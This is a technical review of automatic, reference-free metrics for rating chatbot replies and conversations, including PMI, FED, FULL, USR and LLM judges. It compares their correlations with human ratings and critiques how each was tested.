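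The subtraction also cancels the penalty for bad grammar, because bad grammar makes a sentence improbable with or without the context. As a result, the garbled third reply gets the highest PMI. A smaller weight restores part of the penalty, and with $\lambda = 0.6$ the proper answer scores highest. Li and colleagues still got ungrammatical replies with weights below 1, so they subtracted the second term only for the first few words of the reply.

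By Bayes' theorem, PMI equals $\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$, and the last term is the same for every reply to a given context, so replies can be ranked by how well they predict the context. "My name is John" makes the question easy to guess, whereas "I don't know" could follow thousands of questions. In their second method, Li and colleagues had one network list its most probable replies, which were mostly grammatical, and another rerank them by how well they predicted the context.

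On 1,000 Twitter messages, human judges preferred the reranked replies to those chosen by likelihood alone by an average margin of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). The gain is clear but small, and the judges were told to prefer specific replies, which PMI also favors.

### Conditional mutual information

Ren, Sidhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea in *C-PMI* by adding a possible next remark, $h$. They built on FED, an earlier metric that scores a reply by how likely the user is to follow it with remarks such as "That's really interesting!" Their score is the mutual information between context and reply, given the remark:

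$$\text{C-PMI}(x,y \mid h) = \log \frac{p(x,y,h)\,p(h)}{p(x,h)\,p(y,h)}$$

Splitting up the joint probabilities gives

$$\text{C-PMI}(x,y \mid h) = \text{PMI}(x,y) + \log \frac{p(h \mid x,y)\,p(h)}{p(h \mid x)\,p(h \mid y)}$$

The last term is large if the remark is probable after the context and reply together but not after either one alone. For example, "My dog died" and "That's great!" are both normal things to say, but together they make "What is wrong with you?" much more probable.

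The computation takes four passes through a language model, one for each probability. Ren and colleagues use the average log-likelihood per token, so the second formula holds only roughly. They interpret a large C-PMI as a sign that the remark depends little on the combination, although the algebra suggests the opposite. The method improves the results, but this mismatch makes it hard to say why.

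The test used 455 replies from the FED dataset, which has human ratings for eight qualities. Replacing the FED metric's ordinary log-likelihoods with C-PMI raised the average Spearman correlation with those ratings from 0.147 to 0.239. Most of the gain came from the ratings of how interesting, engaging, fluent and appropriate the replies were. The correlation for relevance fell from 0.134 to 0.128, which is surprising because C-PMI is supposed to measure how the reply relates to the context.

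The baseline in that comparison is the likelihood of follow-up remarks. The study's closest measure to plain reply likelihood is BARTScore, which uses the BART model to compute the log-probability of one text given another. Its average correlation was 0.128.

### Describing the quality in the prompt

Another fix is to describe the desired quality in the prompt. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) puts this description $a$ before the context $x$ and scores the text $y$ by $\log p(y \mid a, x)$. To score a summary for fluency, for example, the prompt is a request for a fluent and grammatical summary of the text, and the score is the summary's log-probability.

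This helped only a little. On one set of news summaries, adding the description raised the average correlation over 19 models from 0.380 to 0.402 for coherence and from 0.358 to 0.372 for fluency. Bayes' theorem shows why we might expect small gains:

$$\log p(y \mid a, x) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x, y) - \log p(a \mid x)$$

The score still includes the plain likelihood, and the description only adds a term for how well the reply fits it. In the example above, the log-likelihood of "I don't know" is 3.35 higher than that of "My name is John". The second reply would have to fit the description 28 times better than the first to close that gap.

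For dialogue, Fu and colleagues instead prompted the model with the conversation and a question, such as whether the AI's responses are interesting, and used the log-probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. This is closer to an LLM judge, because the score doesn't include the likelihood of the reply itself. The table gives Spearman correlations on the FED dataset, with GPTScore using text-davinci-001, an early version of GPT-3.

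| Quality | BARTScore | FED | FED with C-PMI | GPTScore ("Yes") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.159 | 0.325 | 0.482 | 0.501 |
| Engaging | 0.226 | 0.176 | 0.370 | 0.496 |
| Specific | 0.083 | 0.230 | 0.287 | 0.214 |
| Relevant | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.128 | 0.452 |
| Correct | 0.076 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| Appropriate | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.181 | 0.444 |
| Understandable | 0.120 | 0.060 | 0.111 | 0.365 |
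| Fluent | 0.140 | 0.015 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Average | 0.128 | 0.147 | 0.239 | 0.383 |

GPTScore does best by far on relevance and correctness, but it also uses a much larger model than the others, so the table doesn't show how much of its lead comes from the method. Fu and colleagues also used random subsets of some datasets to save money, so the columns may not cover the same replies. The wording of the question also matters a lot. With a smaller GPT-3 model, asking whether a response was interesting gave a correlation of 0.308 with human ratings of interest, and asking whether it was interesting, specific and engaging gave 0.486.

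### Predictable, but not necessarily true

Reply likelihood measures how predictable a reply is to a particular model, which makes it useful for catching gibberish. PMI also checks whether the reply is specific to the context, but neither score checks whether it is true. Li and colleagues' network scored "My name is Robert." at −1.55 per token and "My name is John." at −1.58, but we can't use these scores to determine the speaker's name. A model that has learnt a fact may well give the true answer a higher probability, but it may also give a higher probability to a false answer that many people repeat.

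A reply's usefulness is also hard to judge from its wording. Wrong directions to the station can be as fluent and specific as the right ones, and the listener finds out they are wrong only after following them.

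## Can the likely next remark show whether a reply was good?

If a user answers a chatbot with "What are you talking about?", the chatbot's last reply was probably bad. Waiting for real users to react is slow, so Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, used a language model instead. Their metric, FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog), measures the probability that the model assigns to certain remarks coming right after the reply.

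Scoring a reply by how likely certain remarks are to follow it avoids some of the problems with reply likelihood. The remarks are the same for every reply, so a reply gains nothing directly from being short or common. If someone has just asked for a name, answering "I don't know" should also make a puzzled remark more likely.

### How FED works

The stand-in user is DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit. For each quality they wanted to measure, Mehri and Eskenazi wrote up to four positive remarks and between one and four negative ones, and adjusted them slightly on ten conversations. The score is

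$$\text{FED}(x,y) = \sum_i \log p(f_i^{+} \mid x, y) - \sum_j \log p(f_j^{-} \mid x, y)$$

where the $f^{+}$ are the positive remarks and the $f^{-}$ the negative ones. Suppose that, after some reply, "That's really interesting!" has a log-likelihood of −12 and "That's really boring." has −15. With just these two remarks, the reply's score for interest is 3, which means that the positive remark is about 20 times as probable as the negative one.

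There are 18 qualities, eight for single replies and ten for whole conversations, and the overall score at each level is the average of that level's quality scores. DialoGPT receives only the reply for most of the reply qualities, but the whole conversation for relevance, correctness and all the conversation qualities.

To test the metric, Mehri and Eskenazi built the FED dataset from 124 text conversations. A person talked to the chatbot Meena in 40 of them, to the chatbot Mitsuku in 44, and to another person playing the system in 40. Five crowd workers rated each conversation and three of the system's replies in it, for a total of 372 replies. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the best version of DialoGPT, with one of the negative remarks for each quality.

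| Quality | Example of a negative remark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **Single replies** | | |
| Interesting | That's really boring. | 0.408 |
| Engaging | Let's change the topic. | 0.318 |
| Specific | That's a very generic response. | 0.267 |
| Relevant | Don't change the topic! | 0.152 |
| Correct | You're not understanding me! | 0.133 |
| Semantically appropriate | That makes no sense! | 0.155 |
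| Understandable | I don't understand at all! | 0.111 |
| Fluent | Is that real English? | 0.224 |
| Overall | | 0.209 |
| **Whole conversations** | | |
| Coherent | You're making no sense at all. | 0.251 |
| Recovers from errors | You're really confusing. | 0.165 |
| Consistent | Stop contradicting yourself! | 0.116 |
| Diverse | Stop repeating yourself! | 0.420 |
| Discusses topics in depth | Stop changing the topic so much. | 0.476 |
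| Likeable | I don't like you. | 0.262 |
| Understands the user | What are you trying to say? | 0.306 |
| Flexible | I don't want to talk about that! | 0.293 |
| Informative | You don't really know much. | 0.288 |
| Inquisitive | You don't ask many questions. | 0.163 |
| Overall | | 0.443 |

Mehri and Eskenazi attribute the differences to DialoGPT's training data, which comes from Reddit. Posts there vary a lot in how interesting they are, but most are understandable, so the data contains few reactions to gibberish. Threads also have many participants, and people seldom point out that someone has contradicted an earlier post.

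The raters agreed well. For overall quality, single ratings correlated with the average at 0.82 for replies and 0.83 for conversations. These figures are a bit inflated, because the researchers dropped the rating furthest from the mean if it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest of five ratings is always that far away unless all five are equal, so every item the raters disagreed on lost its most extreme rating.

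FED's results vary with the model used and from study to study. With the other three versions of DialoGPT, the overall correlation for single replies was only 0.09 to 0.12. Yeh and colleagues ran FED on the same dataset and got 0.09 for replies and 0.32 for conversations. For fluency, the correlation was 0.22 in the original study, 0.02 when Ren and colleagues reimplemented the metric, and −0.13 in a third set of results that they quote.

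### What FULL changed

De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, used the same idea in a simpler metric called FULL, for follow-up log-likelihood. In principle, the most important change is which text the model scores. The formula above contains only the probability of the remark, but De Bruyn and colleagues describe FED as computing the likelihood of the conversation, the reply and the remark together. Ren and colleagues also describe it this way and add that it averages over all the tokens.

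Averaging log-probability over the conversation and the remark together can hide a large change in the remark's likelihood. Take a conversation of 80 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, followed by a six-token complaint. If the complaint's log-likelihood rises from −20 to −12, the complaint becomes about 3,000 times as probable, but the average over all 86 tokens rises by only 0.09. If instead the conversation's average log-probability rises slightly, to −2.8, the overall average rises by 0.19.

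Most of this effect cancels when there are equal numbers of positive and negative remarks, but without positive remarks the score largely measures how surprising the conversation is. In De Bruyn and colleagues' list of FED's remarks, diversity and topic depth have only negative ones. FED also does best on these two qualities when scoring whole conversations, perhaps because any next remark is harder to predict in a varied conversation.

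FULL scores only the remark, given everything before it. It also replaces the 18 qualities with a single overall score, because in early experiments a remark written to measure one quality often correlated better with another.

The researchers then looked for the best scorer and the best remarks. They tried several sizes of DialoGPT, GPT-2 and BlenderBot, a chatbot model, and chose the version of BlenderBot with 400 million parameters, which did nearly as well as one with 3 billion. With that model, they computed the correlation between each of FED's 63 remarks and the human ratings, combined the rankings for replies and conversations, removed near-duplicates and kept the top five. All five are negative. In the notation used here, the score is

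$$\text{FULL}(x,y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{5} \log p(f_i \mid x, y)$$

The minus sign is not in the paper's formula. De Bruyn and colleagues write that a likely remark has a "low log-likelihood", but its log-likelihood is high, meaning closer to zero. Their results make sense if they used the negative log-likelihood, which language-model software commonly reports as the loss. A high FULL score then means that the complaints are improbable and the reply is good.

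For example, suppose a user says "I passed my driving test" and we compare two replies. The log-likelihoods below are invented.

| Remark | After "Congratulations! Was it your first try?" | After "My sister sells carpets." |
|---|---|---|
| Not really relevant here. | −22 | −15 |
| You're really confusing. | −19 | −14 |
| You're really boring. | −18 | −17 |
| What are you trying to say? | −17 | −11 |
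| You don't seem interested. | −20 | −16 |
| Sum | −96 | −73 |
| FULL score | 96 | 73 |

The first reply correctly scores higher. Without the minus sign, the second would. All the complaints are unlikely, and even "What are you trying to say?" has a probability of only about 1 in 60,000 after the second reply, though that is about 400 times its probability after the first. The score is therefore useful only for comparing replies.

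### Did FULL win a fair comparison?

De Bruyn and colleagues compared FULL with the twelve metrics that Yeh and colleagues had run on the FED dataset. The closest competitor was DynaEval, which represents a conversation as a graph and learns to tell well-formed conversations from corrupted ones.

| Metric | Single replies | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| FED, as run by Yeh and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.32 |
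| FED, as first reported | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| DynaEval | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| FULL | 0.51 | 0.69 |

The comparison between FULL and DynaEval isn't fair, because De Bruyn and colleagues chose FULL's scorer and five remarks for their correlation with the same ratings of 372 replies and 124 conversations that they then used to test it. Some of the correlations they chose from will have been high by chance, which inflates FULL's final result. DynaEval didn't have this advantage. Choosing on half of the conversations and testing on the other half would have solved the problem without new data.

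For single replies, I doubt that the choice of remarks explains much of the lead. De Bruyn and colleagues report the correlation for each remark on its own, and all but six of the roughly 40 negative remarks beat DynaEval's 0.32, so one picked at random would usually have beaten it too. The effect of choosing the scoring model is harder to estimate because all of these figures come from the winning model. The researchers also didn't test their other changes one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

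The lead for whole conversations is less certain. With 124 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.69 is roughly 0.58 to 0.77, even before allowing for the selection, and it overlaps with the interval around DynaEval's 0.55. Combining remarks didn't help here either, since "That's not really relevant here." alone had a correlation of 0.70, slightly higher than the full metric's.

The 0.69 may also partly reflect differences between the speakers. The average overall rating was 3.10 for conversations with Mitsuku, 4.11 for those with Meena and 4.60 for those between two people. If the ratings of single conversations have a standard deviation of one point (an assumption, as Mehri and Eskenazi don't report it), a score that only distinguished these three groups would already have a Pearson correlation of 0.63 with the ratings. For single replies, the three averages are closer together,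 at 3.81, 4.19 and 3.85, and the same calculation gives 0.17. FULL's 0.51 for replies is therefore more impressive than its 0.69 for conversations.

### Complaints work better than compliments

Negative remarks had an average correlation of 0.39 with the ratings, compared with 0.24 for positive ones. Mehri and Eskenazi had expected a difference like this. "That's not relevant" is a natural response to an irrelevant reply, but people rarely praise a reply for being relevant, so the probability of that kind of praise is mostly noise.

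In De Bruyn and colleagues' results, a positive correlation means that ratings tended to be lower when the model gave a remark a higher probability. Complaints should therefore have positive correlations and compliments negative ones, but almost all the compliments have positive correlations. "I like you!", for instance, has correlations of 0.31 for replies and 0.43 for conversations, so people tended to rate the chatbot worse when the model gave this compliment a higher probability.

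Sato, Kishinami and colleagues found the same thing with new data in *Bipartite-play Dialogue Collection for Practical Automatic Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2022). They collected 550 conversations between people and 11 chatbots, had five crowd workers rate each conversation, and computed FED with a 9-billion-parameter BlenderBot, using Mehri and Eskenazi's remarks and some of their own. The table gives Spearman correlations with the ratings.

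| Human rating | Both kinds of remark | Positive only | Negative only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.329 | −0.367 | 0.386 |
| Specificity | −0.022 | −0.364 | 0.340 |
| Fluency | 0.121 | −0.145 | 0.171 |

The signs here have their ordinary meaning, so the negative numbers in the middle column mean that compliments tended to be more likely as the next remark in worse conversations. For specificity, the numbers for the two kinds of remark cancel almost exactly.

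One possible explanation is that these remarks are all stock phrases. After "Congratulations! Was it your first try?", the user will probably answer the question, which leaves less probability for any stock phrase, friendly or hostile. A dull or confusing reply gives the user nothing in particular to respond to, so all the stock phrases become more probable. If this is right, FULL partly measures whether a reply prompts a specific answer. That is a reasonable goal for small talk, but a chatbot could probably raise its score by ending every turn with a question. Mehri and Eskenazi warn that developers could game FED by building systems whose replies draw the right remarks, and they don't consider it a replacement for human evaluation.

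The asymmetry may also depend on the model. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* scores replies with newer models trained to follow instructions, and its reward again subtracts the likelihood of negative remarks from that of positive ones.

### Results on other conversations

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of FULL's exact recipe on other data. Sato and colleagues' version with only negative remarks comes closest, since it also uses a BlenderBot model and scores only the remark. Its correlation of 0.386 with overall ratings is far below 0.69, although it used different remarks and averaged the scores of single replies over each conversation. It was much better at ranking whole systems. When the 11 chatbots talked to a fixed set of other chatbots, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human one. (Sato and colleagues had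 dropped the positive remarks after looking at the same human ratings, so this result has a milder form of FULL's selection problem.)

FED has done poorly in most other tests. Yeh and colleagues found Spearman correlations between −0.14 and 0.06 for single replies on six datasets. The exception was a set of 200 replies from a simple neural network, which people had rated for coherence, where the correlation was 0.51. On DSTC9, the collection of 2,200 conversations on which FlowScore ranked systems so well, FED's correlation for single conversations was 0.12. For ranking the DSTC9 chatbots, Yeh and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.39 and *Conversations Are Not Flat* (2021) reported 0.56, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

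Other metrics also do much worse on DSTC9 than on the FED dataset. In *FineD-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2022) trained a metric for coherence, likeability and topic depth on automatically constructed pairs of good and bad conversations. In *Approximating Online Human Evaluation of Social Chatbots with Prompting*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2023) gave a GPT-3.5 model instructions and five rated examples, then asked it for a rating. On FED conversations, both came close to FULL's performance.

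| Method | FED conversations | DSTC9 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| FED | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| DynaEval | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| FineD-Eval | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Prompted GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.27 (Pearson) |
| FULL | 0.69 | Not tested |

The FineD-Eval paper gives two reasons for the drop. DSTC9 conversations are longer, averaging 28 turns instead of 13, and they are noisier, so the human raters agree less (correlations of 0.56 to 0.58, compared with about 0.8 on most qualities in the FED dataset). Both reasons would also apply to FULL, so we should expect its correlation to fall too.

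Choosing between candidate replies is closer to what a reward model has to do. Harrison, Rajasekaran and Walker (2023), in *A Transformer-based Response Evaluator for Open-Domain Spoken Conversation*, tested this with Athena, a chatbot in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition that produces several candidate replies at each turn. They measured how often a metric's top-ranked candidate was one that annotators had marked as good. FED's eight reply scores did so 28% to 42% of the time, compared with 51% for the best other ready-made ranker and 71% for one trained on Athena's own conversations. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/89 (allowing for rounding), so the test set may have had only 89 turns. The gap between 42% and 51% could therefore be due to chance, but the gap to the trained ranker is much larger. The eight scores were also highly correlated, which supports FULL's choice of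 a single overall score.

FED gives some bad replies high scores. *What is wrong with you?* (2022) lists four that scored between 4.03 and 4.39 on a dataset where FED's scores ran from 1.74 to 4.39. One came just after the user told the system "you're not a good chat bot". Another was factually wrong, which is harder for any metric of this kind to detect. Someone who gets wrong directions to the station will usually say "Thanks!", so even a model that predicts the next remark perfectly would give those directions a good score.

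## How closely do reference-free scores agree with human judges?

Agreement with human judges depends at least as much on the test data as on the score. Yeh and colleagues found that USR, a well-known metric, had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with human ratings on one set of replies and 0.06 on another, although both sets answer contexts from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations.

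USR is a trained metric, meaning that it uses a model trained specifically to judge replies. Most trained metrics learn from examples that don't need human ratings, because ratings are expensive and a model trained on them may work only for similar chatbots and topics. The good examples are real replies, and the bad ones are random or damaged replies.

### Training on real and damaged conversations

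*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) builds its metric on RoBERTa, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, and trains the model further on human conversations. One part of the metric hides each word of the reply in turn and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden words. This is close to reply likelihood, except that each word's probability also depends on the words after it.

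Another part is a classifier. It receives a context and a reply, which is either the real one or a random line from elsewhere, and learns to output the probability that the reply is real. If both kinds are equally common in training, the best possible output is

$$P(\text{real} \mid x, y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x) + p(y)} = \sigma\big(\text{PMI}(x,y)\big)$$

So the classifier in effect learns pointwise mutual information (PMI). Using the PMI values calculated earlier for "What is your name?", it would give "I don't know" a score of 0.70 and "My name is John" a score of 0.99. PMI doesn't penalise bad grammar, so it makes sense to combine it with the hidden-word score.

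USR combines its parts with weights from a regression on human ratings, so it is not entirely unsupervised, though its makers call it that. They tested it on replies to 60 contexts from Topical-Chat, where people discuss facts they have been given, and 60 from PersonaChat, where strangers with assigned profiles get to know each other. Three dialogue researchers rated each reply. The table gives Spearman correlations with their ratings of overall quality.

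| Score | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR (word overlap with a reference) | 0.337 | 0.253 |
| Hidden words only | 0.309 | 0.080 |
| Real-or-random classifier only | 0.325 | 0.481 |
| USR | 0.419 | 0.469 |

The hidden-word score, which is the likelihood part, was almost useless on PersonaChat.

The test was also easier than it looks because it mixed human and machine replies. One in five of the Topical-Chat replies was newly written by a person, and these had an average rating of 4.80 out of 5, compared with 2.46 for the machine replies. If we assume that ratings within each group have a standard deviation of one point, a score that only separated human replies from machine ones would have a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with the ratings, higher than USR's 0.42.

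*Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2020) introduced MAUDE, a metric trained on more varied bad examples, including random replies and real replies with words shuffled, dropped or repeated. It detects garbled text much better than irrelevant text. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeating words lowered the score by 0.87 on average and shuffling them lowered it by 0.73, but substituting a reply from a different conversation lowered it by only 0.29.

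MAUDE's scores, averaged over whole conversations, had a mean correlation of 0.24 with human ratings of eight qualities. Much of that comes from a correlation of 0.73 with how inquisitive the speaker was. The other seven qualities had a mean correlation of 0.17, and the correlation with avoiding repetition was slightly negative. MAUDE may largely be measuring whether a chatbot asks questions.

In DynaEval, the metric that treats a conversation as a graph, whole conversations take the place of single replies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *DynaEval*, damaged each training conversation by replacing one line with a line from elsewhere, or by shuffling one speaker's lines while keeping the other's in order. They didn't shuffle all the lines because that would be too easy to detect. If the intact conversation scores $s$ and the damaged one $\bar{s}$, the loss is

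$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - (s - \bar{s})\big)$$

which is zero once the intact conversation is at least one point ahead.

Real chatbots seldom make mistakes like these. A bad reply from a decent chatbot is more likely to be dull or slightly off the point, and a metric that has only learned to detect random lines may miss that. Later metrics learned from conversations that had been damaged more subtly. Zhang and colleagues' FineD-Eval paper reports that one of these, DEAM, which trains on conversations whose meaning has been altered, had the best published results on the FED and DSTC9 conversations in 2022.

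### The best metric changes with the dataset

Yeh and colleagues ran 23 metrics on ten datasets, mostly using the original researchers' released versions. The table below gives Spearman correlations for single replies, with averages added. GRADE, another metric trained on real and random replies, tracks how the topic moves from turn to turn. HolisticEval relies partly on GPT-2's likelihoods, and FED on follow-up likelihood. Several datasets are named after the metric they were collected for.

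| Dataset | USR | MAUDE | DynaEval | GRADE | HolisticEval | FED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR, Topical-Chat | 0.423 | 0.083 | −0.022 | 0.217 | −0.123 | −0.135 |
| USR, PersonaChat | 0.418 | 0.298 | 0.171 | 0.352 | 0.113 | 0.000 |
| GRADE, ConvAI2 | 0.500 | 0.304 | 0.131 | 0.571 | −0.010 | −0.072 |
| GRADE, DailyDialog | 0.057 | −0.073 | 0.120 | 0.253 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| GRADE, EmpatheticDialogues | 0.255 | −0.057 | 0.141 | 0.297 | 0.204 | −0.044 |
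| HolisticEval, DailyDialog | 0.645 | 0.364 | −0.009 | 0.697 | 0.764 | 0.507 |
| PredictiveEngage, DailyDialog | 0.640 | 0.060 | 0.160 | 0.622 | 0.365 | 0.159 |
| DSTC6 (Twitter) | 0.166 | 0.128 | 0.246 | 0.122 | −0.004 | −0.083 |
| FED | 0.117 | −0.094 | 0.323 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.113 | 0.140 | 0.361 | 0.162 | 0.055 |

On these nine datasets, seven different metrics came first. USR, GRADE and HolisticEval each beat every other metric on a dataset that their makers had collected. This can happen without any cheating, because researchers naturally train a metric on the kind of conversation they plan to test it on, and they may also choose its design after looking at similar data. As a result, the correlation reported in the paper that introduces a metric is usually close to the best it will ever get.

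Agreement with human judges also depends on the quality of the chatbots. All the replies in HolisticEval's dataset came from a simple neural network whose bad replies are easy to recognise, and most correlations on that dataset are high. The FED dataset contains replies from much better chatbots, and only DynaEval achieved a correlation above 0.2 on it.

USR also agreed with human judges much more closely on replies a system picked from existing human lines (0.415) than on replies a system composed (0.149). This makes sense because a picked line is already fluent, so its most likely fault is that it doesn't fit the context, which the real-or-random classifier learns to detect.

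A simple average of all the metrics had a correlation with human judgments of 0.473 on Topical-Chat and 0.534 on PersonaChat, higher than any single metric on either dataset. Some of those metrics need a reference, though, so this isn't a reference-free result.

### Ranking chatbots and ranking replies

Many metrics that did poorly on single replies looked excellent at system level. On PersonaChat, RUBER, an early metric that partly uses a reference, had a Pearson correlation of 0.13 with the ratings of single replies but 0.997 with the average ratings of the systems, of which there were only four. On ConvAI2, which also had four systems, its system-level correlation was −0.46.

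Six of the 23 metrics ranked the four PersonaChat systems perfectly. A metric that ordered four systems at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing this, so we should expect about one of the 23 to do it by luck. Most of the six therefore probably did measure something, but we can't tell from the rankings which ones were right by chance.

A high system-level correlation can be perfectly genuine and still say nothing about single replies. Suppose that human ratings have a variance of 1, of which 0.1 comes from differences between chatbots and 0.9 from differences between replies by the same chatbot. A score also has a variance of 1. It reflects the differences between chatbots exactly, but the other 0.9 is pure noise. The covariance is then 0.1, and so is the correlation for single replies. Averaging 100 replies per chatbot shrinks both 0.9s to 0.009, and the expected correlation becomes

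$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.009} \approx 0.92$$

This is similar to FlowScore's 0.147 for single conversations and 0.907 for systems. But when the chatbot writes two replies to the same context, this score picks the better one only half the time. A reward model has to make that choice, so system-level results are a poor guide to whether a score could replace a reward model.

### Thirty language models as judges

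By 2023, researchers could ask a language model for a rating. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) tested 30 models on 12 datasets, half with single replies and half with whole conversations. The models are now far out of date, but no other study in this report compares as many.

ChatGPT and Google's PaLM 2 gave ratings from 1 to 5, which the researchers averaged over five runs. The 28 open models didn't follow instructions reliably enough for this. For them, the prompt ended with a question such as "Is the response relevant to the context?", and the score was

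$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

GPTScore had scored dialogue in a similar way.

Many of the datasets lacked human ratings for some qualities, so the researchers had GPT-4 rate those. Of the datasets of whole conversations, only FED had any human ratings. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings of overall quality only, averaged over six datasets for single replies. It also includes GPT-4, which was not one of the 30 models.

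| Judge | Single replies | Whole conversations (FED) |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 13B | 0.488 | 0.681 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.601 | 0.614 |
| ChatGPT | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| GPT-4 | 0.677 | 0.744 |

FULL used a far smaller model and had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 on the same conversations, but unlike the judges, it had been tuned on those ratings.

Training to follow instructions greatly increased the correlation with overall quality. On single replies, it was 0.02 for the original LLaMA 7B and 0.39 for Alpaca 7B, the same model after instruction training. The original model may already have had the knowledge needed to judge a reply, but a yes-or-no question was a poor way to extract it.

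The researchers also took good replies and conversations and damaged them in 14 ways. They counted the judge as successful if its score fell by more than a threshold, set between 0.1 and 0.3 depending on the kind of damage. The table shows the success rates for four kinds of damage.

| Damage | PaLM 2 | ChatGPT | Tulu 13B | Baize 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply | 62.3% | 39.1% | 41.9% | 4.3% |
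| Contradiction | 52.9% | 10.2% | 52.3% | 21.4% |
| Repetition | 12.7% | 13.9% | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| Turns in shuffled order | 44.0% | 53.5% | 13.5% | 0.0% |

ChatGPT had one of the best correlations with human judgments, yet it missed nine in ten contradictions. A judge can do well on average if most replies in the dataset don't contain the faults it overlooks.

The low numbers partly reflect the fixed threshold. A judge whose scores all lie between 0.80 and 0.85 can't pass, even if it ranks the damaged version lower every time, so pairwise accuracy would have been a fairer measure. The threshold may explain why Baize's success rate was exactly zero for most kinds of damage to conversations.

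### LLM judges in 2026

Recent results range from almost no agreement with people to about as much as two people have with each other.

In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) had two people and two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rate replies in small talk between people with assigned profiles. The correlation between the two people averaged 0.44, and the correlations between a person and a model ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Correlations for word-overlap metrics were below 0.2. Zhang and Traum conclude that the models can reliably stand in for people, because statistical tests found no significant differences. But the study had only 20 conversations. A single correlation of 0.44 from 20 replies has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.74, so the tests could have missed a large difference.

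Conversations about programming provide stronger evidence. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) had coding agents fix software by talking to a simulated user. A Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters rated the conversations on a three-point scale, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ones for 360 conversations. The weighted kappa was 0.70 for how natural the agent was to talk to and 0.51 for coherence. The model also agreed with people about which system was better in all 42 pairs whose human ratings for naturalness differed significantly, and in 84% of the 51 such pairs for coherence.

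The results are very different in counselling. *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play both therapist and client in motivational interviewing, a method that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with a background in clinical psychology rated 120 conversations. The table gives the Pearson correlations between two judges' scores and the experts' ratings.

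| Quality | GPT-5 Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to the method | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

(Elsewhere, the paper reports 0.36 for progress and 0.33 for depth.)

Disagreement between the experts can't explain the low figure for adherence, since their kappa for it was 0.79. Empathy is less clear, because the experts gave two of the six therapist models averages of 4.97 and 4.95 out of 5. When nearly every conversation gets the top rating, the ratings vary too little for a correlation to be informative.

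Naturalness has a kappa of 0.70 in the coding study and a correlation near zero in the counselling study, but the studies use the word differently. In the coding study, an agent loses marks if it is hard to understand or frustrating to talk to. One agent repeated parts of its hidden instructions to the user and another often never replied, and faults like these are easy to notice. In the counselling study, experts judged whether a conversation sounded authentic. They gave GPT-5 Nano's conversations 3.20 on average, while GPT-5 Nano itself gave them 4.39.

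So the task and the quality being rated may matter more than the choice of judge. By late 2026 standards, these judges are all small or fairly old. Stronger ones may do better, but a judge validated on one kind of conversation may not work on another.

### The ceiling set by disagreement among raters

Even a perfect judge can't have a correlation of 1 with human ratings, because the ratings contain noise. Suppose the average rating of a reply is its true quality plus an error unrelated to that quality. The reliability $R$ is the share of the variance in the average ratings that comes from true quality. A judge whose scores equaled the true quality would have a correlation of $\sqrt{R}$ with the average ratings.

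The reliability of one rater, $R_1$, can be estimated by the correlation between two raters. For the average of $k$ raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

In the USR data, pairs of raters had an average correlation of 0.72 on Topical-Chat. Averaging three raters' scores therefore gives a reliability of 0.88, which limits a metric's expected correlation with the average rating to 0.94. USR's correlation is only 0.42, so disagreement among raters explains little of the shortfall.

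A judge can agree with one person more closely than two people agree with each other, so agreement between people is not the ceiling it is often taken to be. In Zhang and Traum's study, two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.44, while o1 had a correlation of 0.54 with one of them. A perfect judge could reach $\sqrt{0.44} \approx 0.66$, since only one side of the comparison would be noisy.

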